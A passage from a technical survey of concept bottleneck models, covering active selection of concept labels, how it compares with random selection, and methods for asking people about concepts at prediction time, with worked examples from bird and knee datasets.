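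After 50 requests, the model with bears identified more than 90% of the concepts correctly. When a single model's entropy was used to choose the requests, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, the same as with random choice. This supports both the objection and the reply, because ordinary uncertainty did not help find the confident mistakes and the diverse ensemble did. The answers came from hidden labels in a computer-generated dataset, so they were always right.

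An ensemble reveals a mistake only if some member makes a different one. Covering every possible shortcut could in theory take as many members as there are shortcuts, and each added member increases training time. Marconato and colleagues found five to ten members enough for most of their tasks and used 20 for the driving scenes. The method also depends on fixed rules that connect concepts to answers, which most concept bottleneck models don't have. In their overview of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues mention NeSyDM, a newer method whose concept uncertainty can guide label requests in the same way.

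A cheaper precaution is to reserve part of the budget for questions chosen at random. If a model is confidently wrong about 5% of the pairs, 200 random questions will reveal about ten of these mistakes. Random questions also give an unbiased estimate of concept accuracy, which actively chosen questions can't do because they concentrate on the hard cases.

### How often active choice beats random choice

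Active choice of concept labels has clearly beaten random choice in only a few tests: with bears on the puzzles, with expected information gain in the reward model, and in LICORICE's DoorKey game. It showed no overall advantage in VH-CBM, with plain entropy on the puzzles, or with variance in the reward model. Nobody has yet run a large comparison of the two on concept labels.

There is much more evidence on class labels, and it also suggests keeping expectations modest. Gonsior and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had contradictory results. In a 2013 comparison by Evans and others, random choice beat most active strategies in 89% of the experiments. When Lu and others repeated a large benchmark in 2023, more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random choice. Other comparisons found that uncertainty-based strategies worked best, but differed on which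 one to use.

In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) repeated every experiment 20 times on three image datasets. Active learning alone improved average accuracy by 1% to 4% over random choice. Pretraining the network and adding altered copies of the training images improved it by up to 60%, with the images to label chosen at random. When they combined these techniques with active learning, uncertainty-based selection still gave a small but statistically significant gain, and the successful strategies performed almost equally well. They therefore recommend active learning only for gaining the last few percentage points of accuracy.

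This may help explain VH-CBM's results. DINOv3 is a strong pretrained network, and randomly chosen labels were already enough to predict concepts well from its features, so choosing the labels more carefully could improve the predictions less.

Field studies show the same inconsistency. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites one in which choosing examples by the model's uncertainty did worse than choosing at random for much of the training, and another in which choosing varied examples saved no labels. It also warns against relying on a single random baseline. The reported accuracy of random choice has differed by as much as 13% between studies that used the same data and settings, more than most of the gains attributed to active learning.

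Active learning also causes delays that aren't measured by counting labels. The model has to be retrained after each batch, and annotators have to wait or come back later. On the birds and faces, one round of VH-CBM training took about 45 minutes, though running the concepts in parallel would shorten this. A crowdworker can easily return for five short sessions, but a hospital may find it simpler to book a radiologist for one afternoon and have her label a random sample.

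## Asking a person about concepts at prediction time

Active learning requests labels that will improve the model. A system can also ask a person about the current case while the model is in use. This may improve that prediction, but the model won't learn from the answer unless the answer is stored. The two purposes call for different questions. A label for a blurred x-ray does little to improve a model, but it may be the most useful label for the patient if the doctor has examined the knee and knows the answer.

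### Twenty questions about a bird

Branson, Wah and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, built such a system ten years before concept bottleneck models got their name. A vision program uses an image of a bird to give each of 200 species a probability. The system then asks the user simple questions about the bird's appearance and updates the probabilities after each answer. The user can answer by looking at the bird, without knowing its name. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain, given the image and the earlier answers, according to the lecture slides *taking vision into the wild*.

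Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about the species:

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | species).

H is the entropy in bits. The second term is the part of the answer's unpredictability that comes from people's mistakes.

Suppose a bird is equally likely to be any of four species, two of which have a striped breast and one a hooked beak. If people always answer correctly, asking about stripes gives 1 bit of information about the species, and asking about the beak gives 0.81 bits. If people answer the question about stripes wrongly 20% of the time, the answer is still as unpredictable as a coin toss, but mistakes account for 0.72 bits of that unpredictability. The question then gives only 0.28 bits, so asking about the beak is better. If people also get the beak wrong 20% of the time, that question gives only 0.21 bits, and asking about stripes is better again. The system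 therefore needs an error rate for each question.

The information gained from a question also depends on the photograph. If the vision program gives one species 70% and the other three 10% each, a question that separates the most likely species from the rest gains 0.88 bits, while one that groups it with another species gains 0.72.

Branson and colleagues designed their method to allow for users' mistakes. They report that users' answers made recognition accurate enough for practical use, and that the vision program reduced the number of questions needed. Wah and colleagues later let users click on body parts as well, and measured users' effort in seconds. A 3-second click that gains 0.4 bits gives more information per second than a 7.64-second question that gains 0.8 bits.

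The 2010 system assumed that once the species is known, the image gives no further information about the concepts. This assumption fails for a species with black-winged males and brown-winged females, because the photograph shows the color of the bird's wings. A concept bottleneck model doesn't need the assumption because it predicts the concepts from the image.

### Uncertainty, influence and cost

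Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in the same order for every knee and left open whether choosing them separately for each case would work better. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, took up this question. Their rule, CooP (for Cooperative Prediction), scores every concept the person hasn't yet answered:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost.

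Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability. The rule measures influence by comparing the probability of the model's current answer with the average probability after each possible reply. Chauhan and colleagues put the terms on a common scale and choose the weights α, β and γ on separate data. The system asks about the highest-scoring concept, enters the reply, and repeats until the budget runs out.

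In the simplified knee model, the probability of severe arthritis is 0.71. It would be 0.96 with a bone spur and 0.57 without one. The predicted probability of a spur is 20%, so the weighted average is 0.65, and the spur's influence is the difference between 0.71 and 0.65, or 0.06. Sclerosis has a higher entropy than the spur (0.69 against 0.50) but an influence of only 0.01. If each term is scaled so that its largest value is 1, and α and β are both 1, the spur scores 1.72 and sclerosis 1.18. The system would ask about sclerosis first only if the cost term lowered the spur's score by at least 0.54 more than it lowered the score for sclerosis.

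The influence term can give a concept too low a score because it averages changes in opposite directions. A reply about sclerosis, for example, would move the probability to either 0.80 or 0.60, but the two changes almost cancel. The uncertainty term partly makes up for this. On the bird data, each term alone did better than asking in a fixed order, and using both did better still.

The main experiments used the bird and knee datasets and the chest x-rays in CheXpert. CooP beat both random questions and a fixed question order tuned on separate data. Chauhan and colleagues put the gain from five questions at 5–10% in their summary and at 20–25% in their results section, so its size is unclear. A system that learned what to ask by reinforcement learning did slightly better than CooP on the knee dataset after the first few questions, but no better than random questions on the chest x-rays. An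 "oracle" that used the true answer to pick each question did noticeably better than CooP on all three datasets, so a better rule for choosing questions may be possible.

The researchers also tested labels with unequal costs. After consulting medical experts, they set the cost of each chest x-ray label at 1, 3 or 10, since anyone can spot a support device but some findings need a radiologist. For the bird and knee images, they drew the costs at random. Including costs in the score gave better results for the same total cost.

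All the replies came from stored labels, and Chauhan and colleagues state that they ran no experiments with people. In one of their examples, CooP requests the shape of a bird's closed wings and the colour under its shadowed tail because the model can't determine either from the photograph. The dataset contains both labels, but a user looking at the same photograph probably couldn't supply them.

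### Which rule works best depends on the test

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several rules, also using stored labels.

| Rule | Concept it corrects first |
|---|---|
| Random | Any concept, with equal chance |
| Uncertainty | The one with a probability closest to 0.5 |
| Contribution | The one that now counts most in the head's scores |
| Expected change | The one whose true value should change the prediction most |
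| Expected certainty | The one whose true value should leave the least doubt about the answer |

On the birds, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty. When each correction covered a whole group of concepts, such as wing colour, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. At 7.64 seconds per question, ordering the groups by uncertainty saves about half a minute per bird.

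Computing time hardly matters in comparison, since the expected-change rule takes only about 7 milliseconds to run the head 226 times for each bird. Sharing one budget of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult images get more, usually worked better than giving every image the same number.

The ranking of the rules changed with the test conditions. On the skin photographs from SkinCon, expected change worked best, though its lead over random order was smaller than the best rule's lead on the birds. Expected certainty did worse than random order on the birds with sequentially or jointly trained models. On artificial data, it was the best usable rule when classes came in groups of ten with similar concepts, but worse than random order without such groups. Uncertainty became less useful when the input was very noisy, perhaps because a poor concept predictor's uncertainty is also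 a poor guide to its mistakes.

On the skin photographs, corrections raised the error of sequentially and jointly trained models whichever rule the researchers used. Even in the best case, correcting all 22 concepts left an error of about 29%, compared with zero on the birds.

The success on the birds depends heavily on class-level labels. When the researchers repeated the test with the crowdworkers' original answers for each photograph, corrections in random order or by uncertainty no longer reduced the error. Even when they used the true labels to find the largest concept errors and corrected those first, the error began to rise again after about ten corrections. Results based on species descriptions may therefore not carry over to users who describe individual birds. However, the original answers contain many mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well careful labels for each photograph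 would work.

Correct answers can also cause wrong predictions. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on the majority label may misidentify a tern with white underparts if someone correctly enters "white", and name it correctly only if they enter "black".

### A fixed order that lets the expert stop early

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, return to one order for all images, so that an expert can check the first few concepts and stop. Before training, their method builds the list by repeatedly adding the concept c with the highest value of

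I(c; y) − average of I(c; each concept already chosen).

The first term is the mutual information between the concept and the answer y, and the second penalises repetition. "Red breast" and "red chest" both help to identify a robin, but once one is on the list, the other adds almost no information. The model has separate heads for the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, all trained together. After checking the first 16 concepts, the expert uses the head that depends only on those 16.

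Without corrections, the 16-concept head identified bird species with 63.2% accuracy and the 112-concept head with 73.2%. When stored labels replaced the predicted values, the 16-concept head reached 88.7% and the 32-concept head 98.5%. The 112-concept head reached only 91.9% with the same 32 corrections, because it still used 80 predicted values, so having separate heads helps. The evidence for the concept order is weaker, because the correction tests compared it with a random order and not with rules such as CooP, which choose concepts for each image.

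Chen and colleagues also claim that the expert's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K. Their proof assumes that each level of the list is r times as long as the previous one, and that the chance of having to go to each level is γ times the chance for the level before. The work grows logarithmically only if γ is exactly 1/r. If γ is smaller, the work stays below a fixed limit, and if γ is larger, it grows as a power of K. On the birds, they estimated γ at 0.96, with a rather poor fit (R² = 0.48). If levels double in length, the work would then grow as K^0.95, almost in proportion to K. If the estimate instead describes steps of one concept each, it doesn't test the theorem's assumption. The measured savings on the birds don't depend on this proof.

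The most striking result is near-perfect accuracy on celebrity faces after three corrections. The task was to predict the label "attractive", which is also the first concept in the published ranking. If the experiment used that ranking, the first correction gave the model the label it was supposed to predict, which would explain the accuracy.

The bird list probably attaches some names to the wrong concepts. It reports a mutual information of 0.676 (in natural logarithms) for "spatulate bill", which is possible only if between 41% and 59% of the photographs show the concept. Spoon-shaped bills are far less common than that. Wrong names would not affect a simulation, but they would mean asking an expert the wrong questions.

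### Practising for corrections during training

An ordinary concept bottleneck model never receives corrections in training, so nothing prepares it to use them well. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, add simulated corrections to the training of concept embedding models, the type that represents each concept by two lists of numbers. At each training step, the method corrects about a quarter of the concepts at random and then up to six more, which a small network called the policy selects. The task loss is a weighted average:

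(loss before the policy's corrections + 1.1^T × loss after them) / (1 + 1.1^T),

where T is the number of corrections the policy selected. After six of them, a wrong answer counts 1.77 times as much as one before them. The policy learns by imitating an oracle that always picks the concept whose true value would most raise the probability of the right answer. The training data contain the right answers, so this oracle is available during training, and the policy takes its place when the model is in use.

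Without corrections, the new model named 78.0% of bird species correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. It gained about ten percentage points when the researchers corrected a random quarter of the concepts, and outperformed every other model they tested. After many corrections, the new model with randomly chosen concepts was more accurate than the ordinary one with concepts chosen by the oracle. The learned policy chose concepts about as well as CooP or better, and ran up to twice as fast.

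Training a model to respond to corrections can make its explanations worse. The average area under the ROC curve for the bird concepts was 0.896 with the strongest emphasis on learning what to ask and 0.934 with the weakest. The model also leaked more information than ordinary concept bottleneck or embedding models. Corrections leave this extra information in place, so training may have rewarded the model for using it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that a model that responds strongly to corrections also responds strongly to malicious ones. Their experiments used stored labels, and they leave large user studies to future work.

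### Who chooses, and who is right

Users can also choose which concepts the model uses. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, train a prediction head that works with any subset of concepts. In training, they hide random concepts and mark them as missing in the head's input, so that it doesn't treat a hidden concept as an absent one. A user can then exclude a sensitive concept, such as a person's sex, without retraining the model. When an algorithm chose the concepts, six of the 28 groups of bird concepts were enough to reach the model's best accuracy.

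The researchers then asked real people to choose concepts for 900 bird images. People differed in how many they wanted and tended to prefer concepts that were less informative about the species. This supports having the system choose the questions. The study does not show how accurately people would answer questions about the concepts they selected.

A system that chooses the questions should also consider whether the person is likely to know the answer. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept predictor a third option besides "present" and "absent", which is to defer to a person. The final prediction has the same option. A mistake by the model costs 1. Deferring costs λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore defer when

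chance that the model is wrong > λ + chance that the person is wrong.

If the model is wrong 30% of the time on cases like this one and the person 10%, deferring is worthwhile as long as λ is below 0.2. To learn when people are likely to be right, the model needs examples of their answers as well as the correct labels.

One test used real people's stored class labels for 10,000 everyday photographs, while their answers about concepts were assumed to be always correct. When deferring carried no penalty, the system reached 98.4% accuracy while making 82% of the final predictions itself. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%. People's class labels were especially useful because the 16 concepts can't separate some classes, such as deer and cats.

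For the bird data, the researchers used the certainty marks in the original labels to simulate fallible answers about concepts, but assumed that people always know the species. With a low λ, accuracy was close to 100% because the system left almost every final answer to the simulated expert. With a higher λ, deferring concepts did not help. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, so the simulated people probably had little to add.

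### Giving an answer without an explanation

If nobody is available to ask, a model can give an answer without an explanation. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, train the concept predictor to predict the task label as well. If no concept has a probability above 0.75, the model skips the head, outputs the concept predictor's label directly and reports no concepts.

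The method preserves task accuracy when many concept labels are missing. In one test, models had to tell living things from objects in everyday photographs. With 75% of the concept labels removed, an ordinary concept bottleneck model got 50% right, no better than guessing, while the new model got 95.5%. But the new model explained only 0.5% of its answers, and even with all the labels it explained only 65%. On handwritten digits and clothing with 75% of the labels missing, it explained at most 0.2% of its answers, so in practice it worked as an ordinary network.

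The rule for abstaining suits these datasets because each image has exactly one true concept, such as "frog" or "ship". It would work less well for images of birds, which each have many true concepts. A model with high confidence in its prediction about the beak and low confidence in all its others would pass the test and give a full explanation, even though most of it would be guesswork. A separate threshold for each concept would avoid this and show which concepts to ask a person about.

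### Using an answer more than once

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* describes a method that reuses people's corrections on later cases. The method keeps two memories, one for the internal encodings of examples the model got wrong and one for the corrections people made to them. When a new example's encoding is close enough to one in the first memory, the system can warn that the model is probably making a mistake, or apply the stored correction automatically.

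How much work this saves depends on how close two cases must be for the system to reuse a correction. A strict limit makes people correct nearly identical cases again, while a loose one applies corrections where they don't belong. If a user changes "black wing" to "brown wing" for a female bird, the system should reuse the correction for other females of the species, but not for a male with a similar encoding. In doubtful cases, a warning is safer than automatic reuse because a person can look at the wing before the value changes.
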